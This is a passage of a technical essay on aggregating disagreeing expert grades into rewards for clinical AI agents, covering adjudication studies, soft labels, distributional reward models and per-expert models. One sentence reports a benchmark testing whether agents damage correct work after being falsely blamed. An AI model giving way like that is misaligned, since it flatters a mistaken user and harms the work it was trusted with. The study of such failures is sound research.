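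The five experts' marks for the sepsis plans all lie between 1 and 9, so they can be used to test the method. Plan A (8, 8, 8, 1, 1) has a median of 8, but its marks count as disagreement under the stricter rule based on regions. (Five experts are too few for the three-and-three rule.) Plans B and C have medians of 4 and 6, so both are uncertain. Many users of the method also class a plan as uncertain when the panel is divided. That would put all three plans in the same category, giving an agent no reason to prefer any of them, and hide the difference between Plan A, which split the panel, and Plan C, which everyone thought middling. A separate category for divided panels, which *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* calls indeterminate, preserves that difference.

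Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, tested whether different panels reach the same verdicts. For each of two procedures, three panels rated the same scenarios. Kappa among the panels for judging a procedure inappropriate was 0.52 for coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart, and 0.51 for hysterectomy. Kappa for judging revascularisation necessary was 0.83. When the researchers applied the panels' criteria to real patients, the number of operations classed as inappropriate could be twice as high with one panel's criteria as with another's.

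These figures are for whole panels after discussion, so the results still depended on who took part, even with nine members and a careful procedure. A later review, *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity for assessing overuse* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012), is more favourable. A kappa of about 0.5 may be acceptable for estimating how common overuse is across many patients, but it is less reassuring for a reward used to train an agent on whether one particular decision was good.

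### Eye photographs and antibiotic prescriptions

The clearest comparison of voting with discussion concerns diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs on a five-step scale from no disease to the most severe form. They then discussed every image they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

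The consensus differed from the specialists' earlier majority vote on 113 images and was more severe in 97 of them. Of the 210 images that the panel finally graded moderate or worse, the majority had graded 25 (11.9%) as mild or free of disease. Since the panel discussed only disputed images, at least one specialist had presumably seen something in them that the others missed, and could point it out in discussion instead of being outvoted.

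Krause and colleagues compared the adjudicated consensus with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists, and had a retina specialist classify the 193 differences by cause. Missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, explained 36% of them. Marks that weren't disease, such as those left by dust on the lens, explained another 20%.

The majority "missed" disease only if the discussion got it right, and the same three specialists supplied both answers. Some of their discussions also settled where to set the threshold for a diagnosis rather than what the photograph showed. For diabetic macular edema, a swelling near the centre of the retina, the panel's standard included fatty deposits within one optic-disc width of the centre in this dataset and within two widths in another, so the same photograph could get opposite unanimous verdicts under the two standards.

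Krause and colleagues credit a small set of adjudicated images with improving their grading program. They used these 3,737 images to choose the program's settings and trained it on about 1.7 million images with cheaper, unadjudicated labels. But they also enlarged the training set, raised the image resolution and changed the program's design, so we can't attribute the improvement to adjudication alone. A developer who turned adjudicated grades into a reward would be training on them, which Krause and colleagues didn't do.

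In *Lost in Translation?*, Schwartz, Wu and colleagues (2009) had two experts read 70 written hospital cases and judge whether each patient's initial antibiotics were appropriate. Bystritsky and colleagues cite this study as showing that kappa rose from 0.01 to 0.34 and then 0.74, but its abstract gives the final kappa as 0.72.

Working independently, the experts called the treatment inappropriate in 67% and 61% of cases. At those rates, a kappa of 0.01 means they agreed on about 54% of cases, and a kappa of 0.72 would mean about 87%. More than half of the gain in agreement came after the discussion, when the experts applied the criteria strictly. The earlier discussion may have contributed to this gain by showing them how to read the criteria.

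Schwartz and colleagues also compared reviews of 24 written cases with reviews of the same patients' full paper records, and agreement between the two was low, with a kappa of only 0.30. Two experts can therefore agree closely about a summary and still reach a verdict that the full record wouldn't support.

### Disputes that depend on earlier disputes

Sleep recordings are closer to trajectories than a photograph or a single prescription is, because a technologist labels each recording in 30-second windows and each label can depend on its neighbours. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, by Schaekermann, Law and colleagues, three technologists labelled eight two-hour recordings (1,920 windows), disagreed on 29% of the windows, and met to discuss 30 of the disputed windows.

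Three of the 30 disputes disappeared as soon as the technologists settled an earlier one nearby. The same should happen when experts grade agents. If two experts disagree about whether an agent read a blood pressure correctly at noon, they may also disagree about every dose that followed from the reading. It makes sense to settle the earliest dispute, ask the experts to regrade the later steps, and discuss only what remains.

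A technologist's label could also depend on how many times they had reviewed the recording, because patterns near the end changed how they read earlier windows. This came up in three of the 30 disputes, including one that also depended on an earlier dispute. Rereading is legitimate for deciding what state a sleeper was in, but it introduces hindsight when experts judge an agent's decision. A panel should therefore settle each step before anyone brings up what happened next.

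A larger study, *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019), replaced the meeting with an anonymous website. It divided 36 experts into 12 panels of three, and each panel labelled one patient's overnight recording. The experts then took turns reviewing the windows they disagreed on. They could see each other's labels and reasons, and had to cite a guideline rule for their own choice.

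| | Windows | Share of all windows |
|---|---|---|
| All three agreed at the start | 5,806 | 56% |
| Disputed, then resolved | 2,876 | 28% |
| Still disputed after three rounds | 1,667 | 16% |

Adjudication left 37% of the disputes unresolved. The best predictor of an unresolved dispute was disagreement about whether the recording contained a particular pattern, above all the slow waves typical of deep sleep. The experts had the same recording and the same rules and still couldn't agree on what the recording showed, so irresolvable disagreement is not always a conflict of values.

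Experts who had scaled the signal differently on their screens were more likely to disagree at first, but the difference in scaling didn't predict whether the disagreement would last. People grading agents could disagree for a similar reason if one reads the full output of every tool and another reads only the agent's summary. Showing both graders the same material takes less effort than having them debate.

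Panels whose members differed in experience left more disputes unresolved. This is weak evidence about the effect of experience, because there were only 12 panels and each had a different patient.

The 37% unresolved rate is a rough guide to how much disagreement is irresolvable. It could be too high, because each expert had only one turn to review and a longer exchange might have settled more disputes. It could also be too low, because some disputes may have been resolved only when an expert gave way without being persuaded.

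These studies suggest that adjudicating a trajectory will work best when the disagreement comes from a misread value, an overlooked line or a vague grading rule. They are less helpful for judgments such as whether to accept four more hours of low blood pressure, where graders have no lesion to point to and may have no rule to apply.

### What the five experts might discover

Suppose the five experts meet to discuss Plan A, which Experts 1 to 3 marked 8 and Experts 4 and 5 marked 1. Expert 4 explains that the amount of fluid in the plan could kill a patient with heart failure. Expert 1 replies that nothing in the record suggests heart failure. The developer confirms that the patient's heart is healthy, and Experts 4 and 5 raise their marks to 7. This resolves the conflict over Plan A and raises its mean mark from 5.2 to 7.6.

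Before the developer uses the new mark, the experts should regrade Plans B and C, since the same assumption probably affected those marks. The developer should also add to the record that the patient's heart is healthy. A reward model is trained on the record, not the discussion, so without that line it would learn that generous fluids are good for patients whose hearts nobody has checked.

If the developer can't find out whether the patient's heart is healthy or failing, the experts can grade two versions of the case, one for each condition. Experts 1 to 3 might well give Plan A a 2 if the heart is failing. The disputed case would then become two cases with near-unanimous grades, and the agent could learn to treat the two patients differently.

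Suppose instead that everyone had assumed a healthy heart, and that Experts 4 and 5 think early vasopressors are better care. The experts might compromise on a 5, which is close to the original mean but matches nobody's opinion. Or they might defer to the most senior person, in which case Plan A gets an 8 if that is Expert 1 and a 1 if it is Expert 4. Either way, the file will contain five identical marks and look like strong agreement.

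A private regrade after the meeting, as in the RAND/UCLA method, helps expose this. If Experts 4 and 5 return to 1 when alone, the discussion changed only what they were willing to say in front of colleagues.

### Who prevails in a discussion

In an early trial of live meetings, Schaekermann's team noticed that discussions sometimes favoured the most dominant technologists or those the others considered most expert. Holding the meeting by video didn't prevent this. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (2021), a study of panels of three experts, also lists bias from vocal leaders as a known concern about adjudication.

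In the face-to-face sleep study, the three technologists agreed about equally well with one another across all 1,920 windows. In the 30 windows they discussed, the final labels matched two technologists' original labels with kappas of 0.63 and 0.50. For the third technologist, kappa was 0.02, so the final labels matched that person's original labels barely more often than expected by chance. We can't tell from the final labels whether the third technologist was wrong in most of these cases or simply less persuasive.

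All 30 discussions ended in unanimous agreement, although the technologists could have declared a case irresolvable. On the anonymous website, only 63% of disputes ended unanimously. The gap is consistent with social pressure to agree, but the people, cases and time limits also differed, so it can't be attributed to pressure alone.

Experts can still feel pressure when they are anonymous. The website displayed how many experts had chosen each label, so a lone dissenter knew they were outnumbered. One remedy is to show the reasons before the vote count. It also helps to ask anyone who changes a grade why they did, because having missed the potassium result is a good reason to replace a grade, but the others all disagreeing is not.

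No adjudication procedure can supply a view that nobody on the panel holds, so five surgeons may reach a sincere consensus that a mixed panel would reject. The differences between specialties described earlier mostly remained after discussion. A developer can test how much the result depends on the panel by giving a sample of the disputed trajectories to a second panel, recruited in the same way, that hasn't seen the first panel's conclusions.

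### Adjudication in agent evaluations

Recent agent benchmarks have used adjudication mainly to prepare tasks and reference answers. Ding and colleagues took 240 decision points from real patients' hospital records, had a language model draft the reference answers, and had 20 physicians review the drafts. At least 40% of the decision points in each case got an independent second review, and a third physician settled disagreements without the model's input. Potentially harmful actions and critical omissions got extra review whether or not they fell in that 40%. This focuses review where a mistake would matter most, but some other answers may rest on one physician's willingness to correct a draft.

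*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents damage correct work after someone falsely blames it for a fault. Two reviewers independently checked whether each of the 365 tasks was fit to release. They agreed on 340 (93.2%, kappa 0.64), though this measures agreement about the tasks rather than the agents' decisions. The researchers revised the tasks that failed until they passed.

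For both benchmarks, agreement after adjudication would be uninformative because the process guarantees it. In one, a third physician's ruling leaves a single answer, and in the other, the team revises each task until it passes. The same applies to the three experts who traced the failures of agent teams and discussed them until they all agreed. The before-and-after comparison in the antibiotic study is more informative because the experts could still differ when the final kappa was measured. The equivalent for agents would be to have experts grade a set of trajectories, discuss some of them, and then independently grade new ones. Higher agreement on the new trajectories would show that the experts had learned a shared way of grading, and not only settled the cases they discussed.

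### Cost, and cases left open

Adjudication needs several experts to look closely at the same case, often more than once. Schwartz and colleagues report that each antibiotic case took 10 to 12 minutes to assemble and another 10 to 12 minutes for an expert to review. In the anonymous sleep study, each technologist earned $112.50 for about three hours of labelling and review, so one night's recording required about nine hours of combined work from a panel of three and cost $337.50. Specialist doctors would cost more. The researchers had given up on live meetings for the larger study because they couldn't get enough experts together at once.

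Few developers could adjudicate every trajectory used in training, but they can reserve adjudication for the test set, for disputes about dangerous actions, and for a sample of ordinary disputes that shows where the rubric is unclear. The discussions also have some value of their own. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), eye-care workers who weren't specialists understood the reasons for a diagnosis better after seeing experts' discussions than after learning only which of their answers were wrong.

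Some cases will still divide the panel when time runs out. Researchers can record them as unresolved, as in the anonymous sleep study, where one participant argued against forcing agreement on truly subjective cases. The record for an agent's trajectory should include each expert's original and final grades, the reason for any change, and the point on which they still differ. A developer learns far more from "Experts 4 and 5 would start a vasopressor before giving this much fluid, even with a healthy heart" than from a compromise mark of 5. The developer can leave the case out of the reward or train on the separate grades.

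## Distributional targets

A developer who keeps each expert's grade can train a reward model to predict the distribution of grades. For Plan A, the model learns to predict that about three in five experts would grade it high and the rest very low, rather than a single grade such as 5.2 or 8. This kind of target is called a soft label, as opposed to a hard label, which is a single grade.

### From grades to shares

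Suppose the developer sorts the five experts' marks into K = 3 bands: low (0 to 3), middle (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). If n experts grade a plan and n_k of them put it in band k, the smoothed share for that band is

p_k = (n_k + a) / (n + aK).

The constant a works like a few imaginary grades added to every band, so that five experts can't rule out a grade just because none of them gave it. With a = 1, the targets are:

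| Plan | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fluids first | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| B: early vasopressor | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| C: moderate amounts of both | 0.125 | 0.750 | 0.125 |

That smoothing is heavy because it adds three imaginary grades to five real ones. With a = 0.1, Plan A's shares would be 0.40, 0.02 and 0.58, much closer to the actual votes.

The reward model predicts a share q_k for each band, and training minimises the cross-entropy:

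loss = −Σ p_k ln q_k.

The loss is smallest when the predicted shares equal the target shares. If three experts pass a plan and two fail it, the target without smoothing is 60% pass and 40% fail. Predicting a 60% chance of a pass then gives a loss of 0.67, and predicting 99% gives 1.85. If the target is the majority's verdict instead, the same predictions give losses of 0.51 and 0.01, so training pushes the model towards near-certainty about a 3–2 vote.

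Using each expert's grade as a separate training example has the same effect as using the share of experts who gave each grade. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) examines a variant that takes less compute, drawing one grade per case at random for each pass through the data. On average, the objective is the same as with soft labels, but individual updates are noisier, especially where annotators disagree. Training on single grades in this way still includes the minority's view, which a majority vote would discard.

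*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when annotators persistently disagree, the distribution of their answers is a far better guide to the true distribution than any one person's answer. But a soft label, which records the share of experts who chose each answer, also includes their mistakes. On a panel of five, an expert who misread 500 millilitres as 5,000 still contributes a fifth of the label, so it makes sense to correct such mistakes and supply missing facts before calculating the shares.

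### How little two graders reveal

Most HealthBench cases had exactly two graders. If a share p of the profession would pass an answer, two randomly chosen doctors split 1–1 with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is 50% if the profession is evenly divided and 32% if it is divided 80 to 20, so a single split barely distinguishes the two. If every value of p was equally plausible beforehand, a 1–1 split gives a 95% interval for p from about 9% to 91%. A 5–5 split among ten doctors would narrow the interval to about 23% to 77%. Agreement between two doctors is also weak evidence, since an evenly divided profession produces it half the time.

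Borgohain and Mariathas use one measure that allows for panel size, the share of grader pairs who disagree:

D = 2 × n_pass × n_fail / (n(n − 1)).

D, the share of grader pairs who disagree, is 1 for a 1–1 split and 0.6 for a 3–2 split. Across a whole profession, however, randomly chosen pairs can disagree at most half the time on a pass/fail question. D is therefore sound as an average over thousands of cases but a poor estimate for any one of them.

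A reward model can partly make up for small panels by pooling similar cases. If a thousand similar answers each have two grades, its predictions should settle near the overall mix of grades for that kind of answer. This only works if the model can detect which answers are alike. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict expert splits from embeddings, numerical summaries of a text's meaning, and did no better than guessing. They cite a study of eye photographs in which a program shown a disputed image and an undisputed one could pick out the disputed one 78% of the time. Two grades per case may therefore be enough for standardised images but not for open-ended medical advice. A developer can check this by having ten or more experts grade a small sample and comparing the share who gave each grade with the model's predictions.

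### Dermatologists and uncertain answers

The same uncertainty affects the answers that developers use for testing. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied programs that identify skin conditions from photographs. Each dermatologist ranked the most likely of 419 conditions. Earlier researchers had combined these rankings into a single answer by giving a condition one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third, then choosing the condition with the most points.

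Stutz and colleagues instead generated 1,000 plausible versions of the dermatologists' combined opinion for each case. The versions vary more if the researchers assume that the dermatologists are less reliable. A case's annotation certainty is the share of versions that rank the most common top diagnosis first. As a simple example, take the five experts' 3–2 vote. If every division of the profession was equally plausible beforehand, there is a 66% chance that most of the profession sides with the panel's majority.

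Annotation certainty was well below 100% for at least a quarter of the skin cases. A program's accuracy differed by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable versions, enough to change which program looks better. In one case, the leading candidates were melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels. One program left melanoma out of its three suggestions, and its list contained the top condition in 52% or 70% of versions, depending on the statistical model. A program that listed both conditions scored 99% or 100%. The two programs would have scored equally if hemangioma had been the only right answer.

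Stutz and colleagues couldn't determine from data how reliable the dermatologists were, so they reported results for a range of assumptions about their reliability. Adding more dermatologists would make the combined opinion more certain, but it couldn't recover information that the photographs lack.

Majority labels can also make a program look more dependable than it is. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023) tested lists of diagnoses that were supposed to include the right one 72% of the time. The researchers had used voted labels to set the length of the lists, which fell short of that target by 10% on average when judged against the experts' own diagnoses. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that where reference answers are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. If experts split evenly between two answers,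 any one of them has only a 50% chance of matching the reference answer. A fairer test of a reward model is how closely the share of experts it predicts for each grade matches the grades of experts who weren't in its training data.

### What comparisons leave out

When experts choose between pairs of plans, a standard reward model combines their choices by a rule that the developer may not have intended. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effect of hidden context, meaning anything that influences a choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the grader's identity. The paper proves that with enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a standard reward model ranks options by Borda count, the average probability that an option beats each of the others.

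In the five-expert example, Plan A beats both alternatives with probability 0.6, so its Borda count is 0.6. C beats A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, so its count is 0.5, and B's count is 0.4. The reward model would therefore rank the plans A, C, B, the reverse of their order by mean mark.

The Borda count also depends on which other plans the experts compare. Suppose the agent produces two more plans that are slightly worse versions of B. Everyone ranks them just below B, so B beats both every time and its count rises to (0.4 + 0.4 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.7. A's count stays at 0.6, so B now wins, although three of the five experts still prefer A to B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes more generally that Borda can pass over an option that would beat every other one head to head. In training, the agent's policy produces the plans for comparison, so a change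 in the policy can change the ranking even if no expert changes their mind.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by mean when hidden context adds the same kind of variation to every option. That condition doesn't hold here, because the experts' marks differ by seven points on Plan A and by one point on Plan C. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by mean from comparisons alone, however many there are, so a developer who wants the mean should ask experts for marks.

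### Reward models that output a distribution

If marks run from 0 to 10, the simplest distributional reward model outputs 11 probabilities, one for each mark. It can accurately represent the experts' marks for Plan A, which have one peak at 8 and another at 1. A model that outputs only a mean and a variance describes a bell curve, which for Plan A would peak at 5.2, even though no expert gave a mark close to that.

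Siththaranjan and colleagues trained both kinds from comparisons. In the bell-curve version, each option has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. As Fang and colleagues point out, doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all these probabilities unchanged. A 60% preference could come from a gap of 0.25 and a combined standard deviation of 1, or a gap of 2.5 and a combined standard deviation of 10.

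Fang and colleagues address this by also asking whether each output is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. Suppose 84% of experts put a plan above 4 and 16% put it above 7. On a bell curve, those thresholds lie one standard deviation below and above the mean, so the mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5. In their experiments, they took the threshold answers from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the scale of the learned spread didn't come from human graders. If a panel gives numerical marks, the answers can be read directly from those marks.

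*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a shape for the distribution. A language model summarises the prompt and answer as a list of numbers, and a smaller network then refines random noise step by step into a reward. Each run gives a slightly different reward, and the rewards from many runs form the distribution. This flexibility is useful for continuous scores, but if a panel gives whole marks from 0 to 10, the model only needs to predict 11 probabilities, one for each mark.

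The evidence that distributional models beat majority labels is promising but indirect. Fang and colleagues found no consistent gain in accuracy from vote shares alone. They report that their full method, with a variance and the two thresholds, consistently outperformed the alternatives on four datasets with divided preferences, including when they used it to train chatbots. Wang and colleagues report that their model matched or beat a single-score model trained on the same data, and that its distributions had more separate peaks where repeated human ratings disagreed more. But their main benchmark scores use only the average of the sampled rewards, so any lead on those benchmarks doesn't come from using the spread to make decisions. Neither study trained an agent on a specialist panel's grades of multi-step decisions.

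Such a trial would need a control, because soft labels might help only by making a reward model less confident about everything. *Same Target, Different Basins* randomly reassigns the annotators' distributions to other examples as a control. For expert marks, a developer could keep each trajectory's mean but shuffle the spreads among trajectories. If the agent did as well with the shuffled spreads as with the real ones, the benefit would not have come from knowing which decisions divide experts.

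### Turning the distribution back into a reward

A policy still needs one number to maximise, so the developer has to choose a rule for using the spread. A common form is

reward = mean − λ × standard deviation,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Another rule takes a low quantile, such as the mark that 80% of experts would equal or exceed.

| Plan | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation | Mark that 80% equal or exceed |
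|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fluids first | 5.2 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1 |
| B: early vasopressor | 6.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4 |
| C: moderate amounts of both | 5.6 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 5 |

With no penalty, B wins. Once λ exceeds about 0.2, C wins, and no size of penalty makes A the winner.

The penalty can lower a plan's reward when experts give it higher marks. If Experts 4 and 5 had given Plan B a 4 like their colleagues, its reward would have been 4.0, but they gave it a 9 and the reward is 3.6. A quantile doesn't have this fault, because raising a mark can never lower it. However, five marks provide almost no information about a very low quantile, such as the 1st percentile, so its estimate depends on the shape the model assumes for the distribution.

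Penalising spread also gives a lone dissenter a lot of power. If four experts give a plan 8 and the fifth gives it 0, the mean is 6.4, but the mean minus one standard deviation is 3.2. An expert who knows the rule could block any plan by exaggerating. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda counts also give graders a reason to misreport their preferences.

One study tested a low quantile on a chatbot dataset in which some graders had been instructed to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input didn't include which instruction applied. The study used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a chatbot, and counted how often the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

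| Reward model trained on both kinds of choice | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, using the 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categories, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categories, using the 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional models did worse than the standard one until the researchers used the low quantile, so the gain came from using the spread rather than just predicting it. The researchers tested only the reward models' preferences and didn't train a chatbot with them. The disagreement was between two instructions, one of which was about avoiding harm. A cautious rule suits that situation better than it suits a dispute between two schools of practice that are both trying to save the patient.

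### Disagreement is not danger

The spread of expert marks doesn't measure the risk to the patient. Suppose all five experts give a 6 to an operation that cures 90% of patients and kills the other 10%. The standard deviation is zero, so there is no penalty. A harmless breathing exercise that some experts consider valuable and others consider useless could get marks from 2 to 9, and so a large penalty.

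Penalising spread also favours conventional actions. Experts tend to agree about treatments they have all used and disagree about new ones or those that only one school teaches. Plan C wins under the penalty because nobody objects to it, which may be a sensible reason to prefer it when there is little evidence. But if early vasopressors did save more lives, an agent trained this way would learn to avoid them while the profession remained divided.

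The penalty can also fall unevenly across criteria. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), experts' ratings of clinical answers from language models consistently varied more on accuracy than on harmlessness. Applying the same λ to each criterion would therefore lower the accuracy score more than the harmlessness score, whether or not inaccuracy was the greater danger.

A developer who wants a cautious agent can ask the experts how likely each plan is to cause serious harm, and penalise that estimate directly. The developer can then use the spread in the experts' grades for something else, such as deciding when the agent should stop and consult a clinician.

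### Spread over ten steps

If experts grade each step, the developer also has to work out the spread of the whole trajectory. For n steps that each have a standard deviation of σ, the total has a standard deviation of

σ × √(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

Here ρ is the correlation between experts' views at different steps. It is 0 if an expert who is harsher than the panel at one step is no more likely to be harsher at the next, and 1 if their views at different steps are perfectly correlated. With ten steps and σ = 1, the total has a standard deviation of 3.2 when ρ is 0, 6.1 when ρ is 0.3 and 10 when ρ is 1.

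Members of a school of practice apply the same standard at every step, as Psychiatrist C did with boundaries in the study by Jafari and colleagues, so their membership moves ρ towards 1.

If expert scores have a standard deviation of 1 point at each of ten steps, subtracting one standard deviation per step takes 10 points from the total. This is the right amount only if the experts' differences are perfectly correlated across steps. If they are independent, the total has a standard deviation of only 3.2, so the penalty for disagreement is about three times too large. Adding up the variances of the steps makes the penalty too small when the experts belong to different schools, because their differences then tend to persist from step to step.

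The share of experts giving each grade at each step also doesn't show how many would accept the whole trajectory. It is safer to have the same experts grade every step, keep each person's marks together, and measure the spread of their totals.

### Returning a set of treatments

Another approach is to let the agent offer several acceptable actions. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, trained a set-valued policy, which returns one or more near-equivalent treatments and leaves the choice to the clinician or patient. It includes action a in situation s if

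Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ)V*(s).

V*(s) is the best expected total reward from situation s, and ζ is the acceptable loss, such as 5%. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in that situation, assuming the clinician picks the worst action on offer at every later step. Without that assumption, small losses could accumulate. A clinician who gave up 5% of the remaining value at each of 14 steps could end with 49% of the best value (0.95¹⁴).

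Tang and colleagues tested the method on the records of 20,940 patients with sepsis, using a setup similar to the AI Clinician's. With ζ at 5%, the method recommended more than one treatment in half of the patient states. Its estimated value was 84.3 or 89.7, depending on the estimator, compared with 91.6 or 92.2 for always choosing the single best treatment. These estimates come from off-policy evaluation, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge has limitations.

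These sets are based on estimated survival rather than expert opinion, and the two can differ. In some states, the program rated very high doses of both drugs as nearly equivalent to giving neither. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that both choices led to similar outcomes, but few experts would give the two choices the same mark.

A developer could build the sets from grades instead, by including every plan that enough experts accept. If a mark of 5 means acceptance, the set contains only Plan C when all five experts must accept a plan, and all three plans when any two are enough. A clinician who knows the patient's heart is weak could then choose B over A. An agent working alone would still need a rule for choosing, and should apply it to whole plans to avoid the problem that arises when experts vote step by step.

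## One reward model per expert

The spread of marks for Plan A shows that two experts in five object to it, but not whether the same two object every time a plan puts fluids first. A per-expert reward model keeps each grade attached to the person who gave it, so it can predict how Expert 4 would grade a new plan. The developer still has to choose whose prediction the agent will follow, as they do implicitly when averaging.

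### A shared model and a correction for each expert

Training a separate model for each expert would waste data, because every model would have to learn what sepsis looks like from one person's grades. Developers can instead give one neural network a shared body and a separate output for each expert. The body condenses a trajectory into a list of numbers, and each output converts that list into one expert's predicted grade. Each expert's grades train the body and only that expert's output.

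A similar design has one shared reward and a correction for each expert:

r_e(τ) = r(τ) + d_e(τ)

Here τ is a trajectory, r(τ) is the shared reward and d_e(τ) is expert e's departure from it. If y_e(τ) is the grade the expert gave, training minimises

Σ (y_e(τ) − r(τ) − d_e(τ))² + λ Σ (size of d_e)².

The first sum runs over all the grades and the second over the experts. The second sum shrinks each correction towards zero, and λ sets how strongly.

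In the simplest case, the correction is a single number. If an expert's n grades differ from the shared reward by m points on average, the best correction is m × n/(n + λ). With λ = 4, an expert whose grades average 2 points below the shared reward gets a correction of −1 after four grades and −1.8 after 36. An expert who has graded nothing gets no correction, so the model predicts the shared reward.

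A single number captures only strictness. Experts 4 and 5 mark fluids-first plans down and early-vasopressor plans up, so their corrections have to depend on what the plan contains. Other differences are harder to capture. Jafari and colleagues found that marks for empathy and for boundaries had a correlation of 0.90 for Psychiatrist B, 0.40 for A and 0.05 for C. Adding a fixed amount to each criterion wouldn't reproduce this, because it leaves correlations unchanged. (C's boundaries marks hardly varied, which partly explains the 0.05.)

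Another option is to give each person their own weights over a shared list of rewards and learn those weights from comparisons, as in *The Missing Coefficients* (2026). For sepsis, the list might include survival, fluid overload and days in intensive care. This suits experts who agree on what a plan would achieve but disagree on how much each result matters.

### A few groups instead of many individuals

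If experts fall into a few schools, the developer can learn one reward per school without knowing in advance who belongs to which:

1. Put the experts into provisional groups.
2. Train one output for each group on its members' grades.
3. Recalculate how likely each expert is to belong to each group, based on how well that group's output predicts their grades.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.

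A few grades are then enough to place a new expert in a group. Suppose 60% of experts favor fluids first and choose the early vasopressor in 20% of contested comparisons, while the other 40% choose it in 80%. If a new expert chooses the vasopressor three times in a row, the probability that they belong to the second group is 0.4 × 0.8³ / (0.4 × 0.8³ + 0.6 × 0.2³), or 98%.

Poddar and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe a model that infers a numerical profile of a person from some of their comparisons, then uses the profile to predict that person's rewards. The model does not use fixed groups.

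Grouping experts can also give better predictions than individual outputs. In *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), models of like-minded groups of annotators outperformed both majority labels and one model per annotator on subjective text tasks, and took less computing to train. The group models probably predicted better because each had more labels to learn from. But like the three styles of sepsis treatment, the groups may be artefacts of clustering, so the developer should check that they predict held-out grades.

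### Which grades identify a correction

Experts have to grade some of the same cases. If Expert 1 grades only patients with healthy hearts and Expert 4 only those with heart failure, a low mark from Expert 4 could reflect the patients or the expert. Some of the shared cases need to be ones the schools disagree on, because two experts who overlap only on easy cases will look identical.

Comparisons can show that an expert prefers a different plan from other experts, but unlike marks, they can't show that an expert is strict. This is because a constant added to all of an expert's rewards cancels out when the model subtracts one plan's reward from another's.

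The main practical obstacle is getting enough grades from each expert. In the study of doctors' labels described below, only doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images got a separate output. Zhang and colleagues' experts took about 27 minutes to trace each agent failure, and at that rate 1,000 trajectories would take one specialist 450 hours. The study of doctors' labels did not test whether fewer grades would be enough, and a shared body already trained on medical text might need far fewer. Even so, most panels would have to group experts together or use heavily shrunk corrections.

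### What happens when a model knows who graded

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, trained networks to grade diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale from 126,522 photographs. Thirty ophthalmologists each had their own output, and the doctors who had graded fewer images shared another. A panel of three retina specialists decided the grades for the test images by discussion.

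| What the network learned | Test error |
|---|---|
| The doctors' average opinion | 23.83% |
| Each doctor's opinion, then an equal average of the outputs | 21.86% |
| Each doctor's opinion, then a weighted average of the outputs | 20.58% |

A competing method estimated each doctor's reliability, used those estimates to correct the labels, and trained a model with a single output on the corrected labels. Its error was 23.74%, only slightly lower than the baseline's. Knowing who gave each grade therefore helped, even though the researchers wanted only one answer per image.

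The result is weaker support for giving each school its own reward. Guan and colleagues didn't report how well each output imitated its doctor. They also chose the weights by testing how well a combination of outputs predicted other doctors' grades. An output that represented a small school would usually predict those grades poorly and get little weight, much as a minority does under Dawid and Skene's method.

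Personal standards could also explain only a limited part of the disagreement. Two doctors agreed on 55.4% of images, and a doctor who saw the same image again agreed with the earlier grade 70.7% of the time. Doctors therefore disagreed with themselves about two-thirds as often as they disagreed with each other.

*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) used the same architecture, with one output per annotator, for seven subjective text tasks. The model matched or beat the baselines on all seven, and its uncertainty tracked annotator disagreement more closely than standard estimates did. These tasks are more like the psychiatrists' dispute over boundaries than like the eye photographs, but each involves a single piece of text rather than a sequence of decisions.

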